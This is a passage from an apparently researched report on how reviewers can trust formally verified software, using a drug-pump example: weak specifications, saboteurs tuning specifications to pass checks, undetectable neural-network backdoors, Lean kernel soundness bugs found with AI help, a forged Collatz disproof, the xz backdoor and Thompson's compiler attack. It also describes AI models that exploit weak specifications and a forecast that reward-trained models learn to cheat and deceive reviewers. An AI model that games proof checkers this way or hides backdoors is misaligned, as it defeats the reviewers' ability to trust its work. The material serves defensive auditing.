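A reviewer can also test a specification without proving anything by using property-based testing, which generates many inputs at random and looks for one that violates a stated property. Programmers normally use this method to find bugs in programs, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026) applies it to specifications.

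Suppose the pump must display how much more of the drug the patient may receive in the current hour. If a 70 kg patient has an hourly limit of 7 mg and has already had 3 mg, the right answer is 4 mg. The testing software checks that the specification covers this patient, accepts 4, and rejects other answers. It can't try every number, but one accepted wrong answer proves that the specification is too weak. For example, if the specification guarantees only that the display shows a number from 0 to 7, it accepts 5, and the patient could receive 8 mg in total.

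Random answers are often useless. If the software drew 24 hourly doses at random between 0 and 100 mg, the chance that none exceeded 7 mg would be less than one in a trillion trillion, so nearly every schedule would be obviously wrong. Feng instead starts from a correct answer and changes it slightly, by adding 1 to a number or inserting an item in a list. For the pump, the software could move one dose by ten minutes or list it twice.

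Feng tested 292 specifications from two public benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, and found that 31 were too weak. One was supposed to describe the last position of a number in a sorted list, with −1 meaning that the number isn't there. For an empty list and the number 0, it also accepted position 0, because Lean returns 0 when a program looks beyond the end of a list of whole numbers. It accepted −2 as well. The benchmarks' developers acknowledged the errors and had fixed nearly all of those in VERINA by the time of the post.

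The 10% is probably an underestimate, since the method finds only the errors that its altered answers expose. However, the test for wrong answers assumes there is only one right answer. A pump may legitimately give a patient 5 mg or 6 mg, so a clinician would have to sort the accepted schedules into good and bad.

Random testing improves on IronSpec mainly by being faster in languages where proofs are slow. Proofs about single cases work well in Dafny, but Feng found that a budget that covers dozens of them in Dafny covers only three or four in Lean. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), which describes a system that writes Lean specifications and programs with AI, reports the same problem. The system drafts each specification with about ten test cases, then uses another language model and random tests to look for mistakes.

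### Formulas that don't mean what they seem to

Lean's arithmetic can also make a specification too weak. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, and its subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 7 − 50 = 0. If a specification uses natural numbers and requires that "the hourly limit minus the dose is never negative", every dose satisfies it, including 50 mg for a 70 kg patient whose limit is 7 mg. Similarly, if the ceiling is written as "dose divided by weight is at most 0.10", every dose passes when a broken scale reports a weight of zero, unless an assumption excludes that weight.

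Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their checkers look for risky arithmetic, assumptions that can't hold, and concrete values that refute a statement. The checkers reported 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the collections, with about 10,000 problems in total. For 398 of these findings, they also produced a certificate that another program can check, showing, for example, that the statement is false or vacuous.

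Neither number is an error rate. Many of the versions are copies or revisions of one another, so the same mistake can count several times. More than half of the 398 certified findings came from one collection, ProverBench, where the checkers flagged 199 axioms, statements that anyone can cite without proving them. Most of the other findings were warnings, such as one about a division with no evidence that the divisor isn't zero.

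Errors in meaning were harder to find automatically. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to compare formal statements with the original English problems, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about four alarms to find one real error, which is still less work than reading every entry if most entries pass. Newer models may do better.

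AI can also reveal a weak specification by exploiting it. An AI system called Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős surprisingly easily. Until the trivial proof appeared, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant. Reviewers of the pump could deliberately ask an AI for the controller that does the least while still satisfying the specification. If it returns a program that never runs the motor, they know the specification doesn't require the motor to run.

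### Writing the specification a second time

Another approach is to give the original English requirement to a second team that hasn't seen the formal text and ask them to write their own formal version. A solver can then check whether either version allows something the other forbids. If one team reads "in an hour" as any 60 minutes and the other reads it as a clock hour, the solver can return an example in which a patient gets 14 mg within twenty minutes spanning two clock hours. Such a difference means that at least one team made a mistake or the English was ambiguous.

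Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence, because both can contain the same mistake. If the medical guideline has a misplaced decimal point, both teams will copy it. Two language models with similar training may also misread a sentence in the same way, so the second version should come from people or tools as different as possible from those that produced the first.

A variant that takes less work leaves the formal text unchanged and asks a reader to compare it with the source. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs an AI auditor to check the definitions as well as the theorem, and suggests proving or disproving special cases. This combines reading the text with the single-case proofs described above.

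*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) uses questions to measure how well a specification agrees with a program's code. One language model derives questions and answers from the code, and another answers the same questions using only a specification in English. For the pump, a question might be "What happens when the sensor fails?" The specification contradicts the code if the answers differ, and has a gap if it gives no answer. On 15 programs from a sample credit-card system, agreement on 911 questions rose from 59% to 89% after seven rounds of revision.

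This score measures whether the specification describes the program, not whether the program does what people want, so an accurate specification of a dangerous pump would score very well. To test for harm, the reviewers would have to take the reference answers from clinicians instead of the code.

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which writes specifications for existing C programs, has the same limitation. After a verifier accepts a specification, a separate AI agent judges whether it describes enough of the program's behavior, and sends it back if not. On 50 programs from public repositories, the system reached 96.8% precision and 89.0% recall in producing specifications that were both correct and strong. It completed 604 of 811 verification tasks, against 523 for the best earlier method. The agent's check helps catch specifications that leave out too much of what the program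 does, but if the original program has no limit for children, a faithful specification won't have one either.

### An author who has read the tests

All these studies looked for honest mistakes or simple errors that researchers had planted. A saboteur could run the same tools on a specification before submitting it and revise it until the tools find nothing.

A ceiling of 0.20*w* is not vacuous, so a vacuity check would not flag it. The sanity checker checks only whether a quantity appears, so a saboteur can pass it by mentioning the chart in a condition that is always true. Mutation depends on a controller that behaves better than the specification requires. If the saboteur also writes the controller to use the loophole, the versions of the specification that close the loophole fail the proof and do not appear in the results. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that mutation may find nothing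 when the program is as faulty as its specification.

It is also easy to write an exception that a list of examples will miss. Suppose the hourly limit doesn't apply when the patient weighs exactly 83.7 kg and the clock shows 03:17. With weights to one decimal place, there are about 1.6 million combinations of weight and minute, so 500 random tests have roughly a 0.03% chance of hitting the exception. A reviewer can instead ask the solver to prove that the specification rejects more than 0.10*w* mg in an hour for every weight and every minute, and the solver will immediately return the exception as a counterexample.

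A general claim of this kind works even if the saboteur knows it in advance, because a specification passes only if it includes the limit. The saboteur then has to put the harm somewhere the claim doesn't cover, such as the assumed concentration of the drug. Reviewers should therefore put most of their effort into general claims and use random cases mainly to find claims they forgot.

Testers who use single cases can choose them after the approval is in the log, when the author can no longer adapt the text to them. Erata and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this helps. When their system revised a specification using the same questions every round, the specification scored on average 3.7 percentage points better on those questions than on unseen ones. With fresh questions each round, the difference was 0.1 points. Reusing questions made the score misleading but didn't make the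 specification worse, since that version still did slightly better on the unseen questions, at 91% against 89%. A saboteur who knew the test cases in advance, however, would have no reason to improve the specification beyond them.

The saboteur could also use cryptography to get past the solver, by writing a specification that lifts the dose limit whenever the drug's batch number has a particular hash. The saboteur picks the batch number first and publishes only its hash, and no solver can feasibly recover the number from that. A human reader would find a hash function in a dose limit suspicious, and the signing authority could ban such functions from its specification language, but neither defense works if the exception is inside a neural network.

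### Backdoors in learned components

A world model might use a trained network to predict how a patient reacts to a dose, because nobody can write the formula by hand. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that whoever trains such a network can hide a backdoor that no feasible test finds.

The first construction works for any classifier, such as one that labels doses as safe or unsafe. The trainer adds a part that checks whether the least significant digits of the input contain a valid digital signature for the rest. If they do, the network gives whatever answer the trainer wants. An outsider would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, so testing millions of inputs doesn't help. Someone who reads the network's internals might notice the extra part,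 however.

For certain simple training methods, even full access to a network and its training data doesn't help a tester detect tampering. One such method, random Fourier features, starts by drawing random numbers. A dishonest trainer can use a secret key to draw them from a slightly different distribution, then follow the normal procedure. Telling the resulting network apart from an honestly trained one is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Like the secret *d* in Dual EC, the key is useful only to the person who created it.

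The result assumes that the trainer is dishonest, that the auditors have realistic computing power, and that the cryptographic problems are hard. The proof for auditors with full access covers only those simple methods, not the way companies train large networks today. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended it to general neural networks in 2024, but they needed a kind of program obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use.

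The result also doesn't undermine a valid proof about every possible input. If the proof shows that a controller never exceeds 7 mg an hour, a hidden backdoor can't make it exceed that rate in any situation the world model describes correctly. The danger is greatest when the network is part of the world model, because the proof then assumes the network's predictions are correct.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. Suppose a device uses a network to compute an answer that should be proportional to a patient's weight. To get the answer for 70 kg, the device picks a random number, such as 23, runs the network on 93 and 23, and subtracts the second result from the first. The network never sees the original input, so a trigger hidden in that input has no effect. The method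 works only if the network is right on most inputs and the true relationship is mathematically simple, such as a linear or polynomial one. A patient's reaction to a drug may well be more complicated, which is the usual reason for training a network.

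## How could auditors recognize a backdoored proof checker?

A strong specification protects nobody if the proof checker accepts false proofs. A saboteur may prefer to attack the checker, because one flaw in it undermines every approval that depends on it.

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a proof checker. A careful saboteur would disguise one as an ordinary bug, so accidental bugs are the best evidence of what auditors can detect. Researchers found many such bugs in 2026, often with the help of AI.

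### Why one missing check is enough

A formal proof is a list of steps, and the checker tests each step against a fixed set of rules. One common rule lets a proof conclude "B" from "A" and "A implies B". Before accepting such a step, the checker has to ask three questions:

- Did an earlier step prove A?
- Did an earlier step prove "A implies B"?
- Is A the same statement in both places?

Suppose the programmer forgot the third question. "0 = 0" is provable, and so is "0 = 1 implies 50 ≤ 7", because a false condition implies anything. The faulty checker would combine the two and accept "50 ≤ 7". It could then accept a proof that a controller respects the 7 mg limit even though the controller gives a 70 kg patient 50 mg in an hour.

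A flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug. A forger has to exploit it only once per proof, because a single false statement, like a contradiction in the world model, lets the forger prove anything. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by 43 and adding 7 gives 7 = 50. The flaw can even be in an area of mathematics that no pump controller needs, because the forger can bring that area into the proof. To show that a checker is broken, researchers usually have it accept a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition.

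A saboteur would leave the third question in place and make it fail in one odd case that only the saboteur knows about, because deleting it outright would be riskier.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century.

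On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written in Lean and produced with AI assistance. According to Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, the "disproof" passed both Lean's official kernel, which checks finished proofs, and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains how a false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda. The official kernel rewrites certain complicated definitions of data types into a simpler form before checking them. In a rare case, the rewriting dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part. nanoda did check it, but because of an unrelated flaw, it didn't test a name in one kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official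 kernel didn't check.

Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, would have rejected the malformed definition. The proof bypassed the front end with a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, and the repaired version, 4.32.2, is dated the same day. A fix for nanoda's flaw, which Jeremy Chen had reported, had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so Kumar's proof worked only against a slightly older copy of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both flaws were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become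 strong enough to find them.

De Moura concludes that checking proofs with an independent kernel still works, because the forgery needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) give the same advice to anyone who must handle malicious proofs. A pump that gets new software once a year could have kept the old version of nanoda for months.

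The security company VulnCheck rated the flaw "medium", with a score of 6.8 out of 10. Its *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* notes that an attacker first has to get someone to run a metaprogram, for example by persuading them to build a project. This makes it harder to attack a mathematician's laptop, but if a service accepts and builds proofs from any developer, the attacker only has to submit one.

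### Four Lean releases in thirty days

Six days before that fix, Lean's developers had repaired another soundness bug. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). This bug also let a malicious metaprogram prove False, but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder exploits were already possible.

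Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Lean's release notes for that version (2026) list 12 changes under kernel soundness and hardening. Five fix definite soundness problems, including the two from July. On 21 August, Lean's version 4.33.1 (2026) closed another gap in how the kernel checks data type definitions.

A signing authority that approved Lean's kernel version by version would have logged four new checkers in thirty days. Reviewers would have had to read each one quickly because the old version was known to be unsafe, and a saboteur could have added a new flaw along with the repairs. De Moura expects more kernel bugs to be found. Openwall quotes him as writing "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting them.

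Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, says that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq).

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Rocq that an auditor would have missed by relying only on Rocq's reports of its settings and assumptions. Rocq lets users temporarily switch off one of its consistency checks. In some circumstances the kernel failed to switch the check back on, although Rocq's status command reported that it was on. Rocq can also list every unproven assumption behind a theorem, but for a false theorem proved this way, the list showed no sign of the problem. The flaw affected every version up to 9.2.0, and no fix existed when the entry appeared on 24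 August.

### Forged certificates in Linux

A research project for the Linux operating system may be the closest thing to hardware that runs only proven programs. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core after an automatic safety check, which sometimes rejects safe programs. Suppose a program writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − *u* bytes after them. It can't overrun the buffer, but the check records only that each amount is between 0 and 800, so it treats 1,600 bytes as a possible total and rejects the program.

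Under the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), the user can supply a proof that an eBPF program is safe, and a proof checker inside Linux examines it. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, set out to describe this checker formally and found 13 bugs in its roughly 5,000 lines of code. Some rules permitted incorrect arithmetic. For some types of proof step, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the user had written. Other bugs made it read or write memory out of bounds.

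The researchers showed that forged certificates could make Linux accept unsafe programs. Their paper also presents an honest 33-step proof about the 800-byte buffer, and the original checker leaves one step unchecked even in that proof. Ordinary use didn't reveal this, because an honest proof passes whether or not the checker verifies every step.

### Reading a small kernel

The oldest defense is to keep the checker small enough to read. BCF's checker has 50 rules and more than 15 times as many lines as Metamath's. For each rule, a reviewer can list its conditions and find the line of code that enforces each one. The rule for "A implies B" would need three such lines.

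This is slower than reading only what changed since the last version, but it is better for finding these flaws. Several of them were missing checks, and comparing two versions doesn't reveal a check that is missing from both. Cai and colleagues found their 13 bugs when they had to state exactly what each rule guarantees.

Features added for speed deserve the most attention. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on a Lean kernel written in Lean, reports that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types, and direct access to the fields of a data structure, and these extensions introduced soundness bugs. The Collatz proof exploited nested data types in the official kernel and field access in nanoda. Lean 3's clean record may also be partly due to its age, since nobody could search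 it for bugs with the AI models of 2026.

A signing authority could refuse such features and accept slower checking. But even a short program isn't guaranteed to be safe, as the shared counter in Juniper's random number generator showed.

Auditors can now also ask AI to try to construct a proof of False for every checker proposed for approval. If it succeeds, anyone can confirm that the checker is broken by running the proof through it, without trusting the AI. The checker may still have a flaw even if the AI finds no such proof.

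### Running many checkers on the same proofs

In differential testing, reviewers give the same input to several programs and investigate any disagreement, so they don't need to know the right answer in advance. According to slides from a June 2026 Lean talk, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

Anyone can submit a proof checker to the Lean Kernel Arena, which publicly tests each one on a shared collection of proofs. On 28 November 2026, the site listed 36 checkers, written in languages including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX. The collection held 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases without an agreed answer.

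Fifteen checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean (the program from the *Lean4Lean* paper), rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accepted none but declined, crashed or ran out of time on at least one. The remaining nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | 1 | 0 |
| nanoclo | 2 | 0 |
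| vow-lean-kernel | 2 | 11 |
| canonical-min | 2 | 59 |
| lazylean | 3 | 0 |
| rpylean | 4 | 0 |
| metalean-slow | 4 | 19 |
| metalean-fast | 5 | 3 |
| nanoclo-fortran | 6 | 0 |

A suite like this is good at catching old mistakes in new checkers. It's much weaker against sabotage, because the tests are public.

Randomly generated tests avoid that problem but easily miss a rare trigger, like the pump's exception for a single weight and minute. Cai and colleagues compared their own checker with BCF's on 64 million random certificates. If a backdoor opens only for one 32-bit number, a test of that size has only about a 1.5% chance of including it.

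Checkers can also disagree harmlessly. The Arena allows a checker to accept or reject the corner cases, and nano-lean accepts several that the official kernel rejects, although both handle all 97 invalid proofs correctly. A hospital also couldn't require every checker to agree. The Arena's canonical-min accepts only 42 of the 150 valid proofs, so a pump that needed all 36 checkers to agree would refuse at least 108 valid ones. Requiring two or three mature checkers to agree is more realistic.

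### What shared flaws do to the arithmetic

Suppose each checker accepts a given forged proof with a probability of one in 100. If the failures are independent, three checkers all accept it with a probability of one in a million. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something all the checkers have in common, such as copied code. If *p* is the chance that one checker fails and *s* the chance of a shared failure, the chance that all *n* checkers fail is roughly *s* + (*p* − *s*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.001, this gives:

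| Checkers | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 1,000 |

After the second checker, adding more achieves almost nothing, and the only way to improve is to reduce what they share.

The Arena's checkers have much in common. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that this program derives directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". It had the Collatz flaw because it copied the official kernel's treatment of data types. Some other entries are also closely related. The kefir and kefir-wasm checkers have the same version number, as do metalean-slow and metalean-fast. The fast metalean accepts all four invalid proofs that the slow one accepts, plus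 one that the slow one left undecided.

Separate code doesn't guarantee separate failures either, because programmers who have never seen each other's code can still get the same difficult rule wrong. Six of the nine failing checkers accept the same invalid proof, which concerns nested data types. Counting the two metaleans as one program and the two nanoclos as another still leaves four programs. If each program's wrong acceptances were distributed at random among the 97 proofs, all four would share one only about once in 19,000 times. (This uses the lower count from each pair, 2 and 4, along with 2 and 3 for the others.) Picking the most striking overlap after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, but the wider pattern is similar. Of the nine checkers' 29 wrong acceptances, 16 are of five proofs with "nested" in their names.

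The table also assumes that a forger submits one bad proof without targeting known flaws. In the Collatz case, the proof combined a flaw in each checker. A forger who can do that needs to know of only one flaw in each checker, and the flaws can be unrelated. If each checker has a 20% chance of having a flaw the forger knows about, three independent checkers are all vulnerable 0.8% of the time (0.2³). That is 8,000 times the one in a million above, provided that one proof can exploit all three flaws.

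A signing authority that wants several checkers should therefore ask where each one's code came from. Some authors already disclose this. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch ("Not a nanoda fork") that derives certain facts instead of relying on the submitted file for them. kiota accepted none of the invalid proofs and left two undecided.

### Checkers that come with their own proof

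Programmers can also prove that a checker never accepts an invalid proof. This result covers every possible input, including any secret trigger that random tests would miss.

Keel, the replacement that Cai and colleagues built for the Linux checker, shows how this works:

- They wrote the checker as a simple mathematical program in Lean and proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the safety claim is true.
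- They wrote a second version in a small subset of the language C, which Linux needs, and proved that it behaves like the first and never misuses memory.
- They proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so nobody can block the computer with a certificate designed to take forever.

Keel rejected the forged certificates that BCF's checker had accepted. On 1,891 other certificates, it accepted all those that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 more valid ones. It also ran 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker inside Linux.

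Keel's proof still requires trust in the part of Linux that formulates the safety claim, in the formal descriptions of computer arithmetic, the C subset and the Linux functions it uses, in the program that prints the final C code, and in the compiler. A saboteur would target one of these. The device must also be running the program that the proof describes.

A log entry may call a proof checker "verified" when only part of it has been proved correct. The *Lean4Lean* project has proved parts of its kernel correct, and this work exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But the proofs don't yet cover nested data types, which is where the copied Collatz flaw was. A reviewer therefore has to ask which functions the proofs cover and which have been left for later.

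Relying on Keel's proof is also somewhat circular, because the proof is itself written in Lean. An honest team is very unlikely to exploit an unknown bug in Lean by accident, but a saboteur could do so on purpose by submitting a backdoored checker with a forged proof of its correctness. Reviewers can make this harder by running the correctness proof through several Lean kernels with different origins.

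### Keeping the developer's file away from the checker

Lean's metaprograms allow some attacks that don't need a flaw in the kernel. A file can change what the word "theorem" does, so that the text on the screen reads "at most 7 mg in any hour" while Lean proves something else. A program that runs while Lean processes the file can also alter the copy of Lean on the reviewer's disk.

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, deals with this by separating the statement from the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure. For the pump, it would go like this:

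- The signing authority writes the statement to be proved, that the controller satisfies the pump's specification, in a file of its own.
- Comparator builds the developer's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep programs from affecting the rest of the computer.
- The only thing that leaves the sandbox is a plain data file with the finished definitions and proofs, which contains nothing the computer would execute.
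- Comparator confirms that the developer proved the authority's statement, and a kernel checks the proof.

This stops metaprograms from tampering with the kernel while it runs. Hulin's bug needed that kind of access, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator. The Collatz flaw did affect them, because the malformed definition survived in the data file. Another of the flaws that Lean's developers fixed on 10 August also affected them. According to the release notes, users who also ran an external checker like nanoda were protected from such flaws unless that checker had a matching flaw. Comparator can't help if the authority's own statement is too weak.

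Reviewers can also safely examine the data file afterwards by loading it into a fresh copy of Lean and testing each definition. One simple test is to turn every definition back into ordinary Lean text and process it again. The false Collatz proof immediately produces an error in this test because the front end contains the check that the kernel lacked. A program can repeat the test for thousands of definitions and report the ones that fail.

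### A bet on 48 hours

The LessWrong post is mainly the announcement of a bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas. Max has about eight years of experience with formal methods, and Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. They have bet $256 on whether all of the following will happen within a year of the post:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
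- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, for instance because it claims an important result.
- They or others still need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a weakness in Lean.

Max bets that it will happen, and the loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

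Max expects AI companies to train models on Lean proofs, rewarding the attempts that the checker accepts. Models trained this way often learn to cheat, and he thinks they'll become good enough at it to deceive people who look at the result. His work in cybersecurity has also taught him that nobody can guarantee security.

Thomas agrees that AI will find and exploit more soundness bugs. He thinks defenders have the advantage because a forgery has to look normal under every test, and they can invent new tests at any time. The commands that a metaprogram needs in order to cheat are also unusual and easy to search for. He is more worried about size, since an AI can hide a small trick in 100 million lines. He admits that his analysis barely covers wrong statements.

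The Collatz proof was public for about three days before Gopinathan traced the flaw. But Max says everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, noticed the cheating, so the delay may have come mostly from people taking a while to look.

Either result of the bet would apply only partly to a log of approvals. A solution to a famous problem attracts experts who expect to find a mistake. But a forged proof that a drug pump stays below 7 mg an hour would claim something everybody already believes, so two experienced Lean programmers might never open the file.

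## Is the proof checker that runs the one that was reviewed?

Reviewers look for soundness bugs in a proof checker's source code, the text that programmers write. The pump runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that text. A log entry for a checker usually holds a hash of the binary, because the pump can compute that hash and compare it. If someone added one line to nanoda's source just before compiling it, a reviewer could read all the published code and find nothing wrong, even though the pump's binary was compiled from different code.

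### Rebuilding a logged binary

A reproducible build yields the same binary, bit for bit, whoever compiles the source. Reviewers can therefore compile the source and compare the hash of their binary with the hash of the one that runs. They don't need to read the binary, which is far slower than reading source.

According to transparency.dev, each entry in the firmware log of the USB Armory, a computer the size of a USB stick, records a commit hash (which identifies one exact version of the source), the toolchain (the compiler and related tools), and the hash of the binary. WithSecure's *armory-drive-log* (2023) includes a program that follows the log continuously.

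The makers of a related device, the ArmoredWitness, explain the process in more detail. ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* prints a real entry, which lists the component, the commit, version 1.22.0 of the TamaGo compiler, eleven build settings, and the hash of the resulting 17 MB program. For each new entry, the monitoring program in ArmoredWitness' *verify build* does the following:

- It downloads the source code at the listed commit.
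- It confirms that the version tag in the repository points to that commit.
- It compiles the code in a prepared environment with the right tools.
- It hashes the result and compares it with the logged hash.

The sample output covers four entries, and one, number 126, fails. The rebuilt binary's hash differs from the logged one but matches the hash that entry 127 lists for another commit with the same version number. That looks more like a mix-up than an attack, though the hashes can't show which it was. The program keeps the files from the failed build so that a person can investigate.

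Failures like this often have harmless causes, such as a compiler storing the time or a folder name in the binary. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found that many organizations don't record enough information to recreate their own binaries. A signing authority should therefore confirm that outsiders can reproduce a checker's build before approving it. If half the entries fail for harmless reasons, nobody will look closely at a harmful failure.

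A match proves that the listed toolchain turns the listed source into the logged binary. The source may still contain a soundness bug, the toolchain may insert malicious code, and the pump may be running a different binary.

The ArmoredWitness has several defenses against that last problem. Each time it starts, one layer of software checks that the next layer is in the log before launching it. The device also records the newest version it has run and will not run older ones. A pump would need this too, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a Lean kernel from before the Collatz fix. The makers admit that they could secretly produce devices with all these checks disabled, so they give owners a tool that copies the firmware out of the device and compares it with the log. A hospital could check a few of its pumps the same way.

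### The line that was only in the archive

The attack on xz in 2024 shows why it matters which copy of the source people rebuild. xz is a compression program, and many Linux systems use its library, liblzma. On 29 March 2024, Freund reported malicious code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates these releases to late February and 9 March.

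The xz project published its source in a public repository, which recorded every change, and in release archives, which were packaged copies for people who wanted to compile a finished version. The archives contained a malicious line that was not in the repository. Most of the attack code was in the repository, however, disguised as two compressed test files that no test in version 5.6.0 used.

The attack worked like this:

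- When someone prepared to compile the archive, the extra line started a hidden script.
- The script continued only on 64-bit PC Linux, with the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package. Freund thinks the packaging condition was there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.
- The script changed the build instructions so that code hidden in the test files ended up in liblzma.
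- When the SSH server, which handles remote logins, started normally, that code took over a function the server uses to check keys.

SSH doesn't use liblzma directly. But Debian and several other distributions had modified the SSH server to report to systemd, which manages a computer's services, and systemd's library uses liblzma. Freund hadn't worked out exactly what the code let an attacker do, but because it ran before the user had logged in, he thought it probably allowed some form of unauthorized access.

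Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor after noticing two symptoms on Debian's development version. Logins used a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, reported problems in liblzma. In his measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the malicious code was slowly searching the program's tables of function names. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to the xz project.

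The person who committed the malicious files had tried to remove the Valgrind errors in version 5.6.1 and had discussed these "fixes" on several mailing lists. Freund therefore thought it less likely that an outsider had broken into that person's computer. Few distributions had adopted the two versions by then, most of them only in pre-release systems.

The way the backdoor worked implies the following about possible checks:

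| Check | Would it have caught the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Reading the repository | Probably not, because the trigger was missing and the rest looked like test data |
| Looking up the archive's hash in a log | No, because the project itself had released that archive |
| Rebuilding a Debian package from the archive | No, because the rebuilt package would contain the same backdoor |
| Rebuilding from the repository | Yes, if honest builds from the two sources normally match |
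| Comparing the archive with the repository, file by file | Yes, if someone had investigated every difference |
| Measuring speed and memory errors | Yes, and this is how Freund found it |

Release archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, which makes the two harder to compare file by file. A reviewer would have had to find one bad line among many harmless differences.

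A log like the USB Armory's would have helped, because its entries identify a commit, so rebuilders start from the repository. But the attacker could also change the repository. If the malicious line had been there too, the rebuild would have matched, and only someone reading the code could have noticed it. So a reproducible build can't stop a dishonest programmer, but it does ensure that any tampering appears in the source code reviewers read, unless the compiler inserts it.

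### A compiler that recognizes its target

Everyone who checks a log entry uses the toolchain it lists. If the compiler in that toolchain secretly adds a backdoor, they all get the same bad binary, so their hashes match.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to do this without leaving a trace in any source code. A C compiler is usually written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made two changes to the compiler's source:

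- When the compiler processes the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that works for every user.
- When the compiler processes its own source, it adds both of these changes to the result.

Ken Thompson added a backdoor to a compiler's source, compiled it once, installed the resulting binary, and restored the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another backdoored compiler. A similar compiler could recognize a proof checker and leave out the test that "A" and the first part of "A implies B" are the same statement.

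Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the idea of a backdoored compiler in a 1974 security review for the US Air Force. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) runs Thompson's original code, which is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. The backdoor increases the compiler binary from 10,724 to 12,918 bytes. Thompson once arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the backdoored compiler. A bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, so the group noticed something odd and eventually got a clean version. Without that bug, they might not have noticed.

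### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's method for detecting this attack, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler with a different origin. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source, there are four steps:

- Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler itself. The result should be an exact copy. If it isn't, the build isn't reproducible and the test can't go on. A backdoored compiler can pass this step.
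- Compile the same source with the second compiler. This gives an intermediate compiler.
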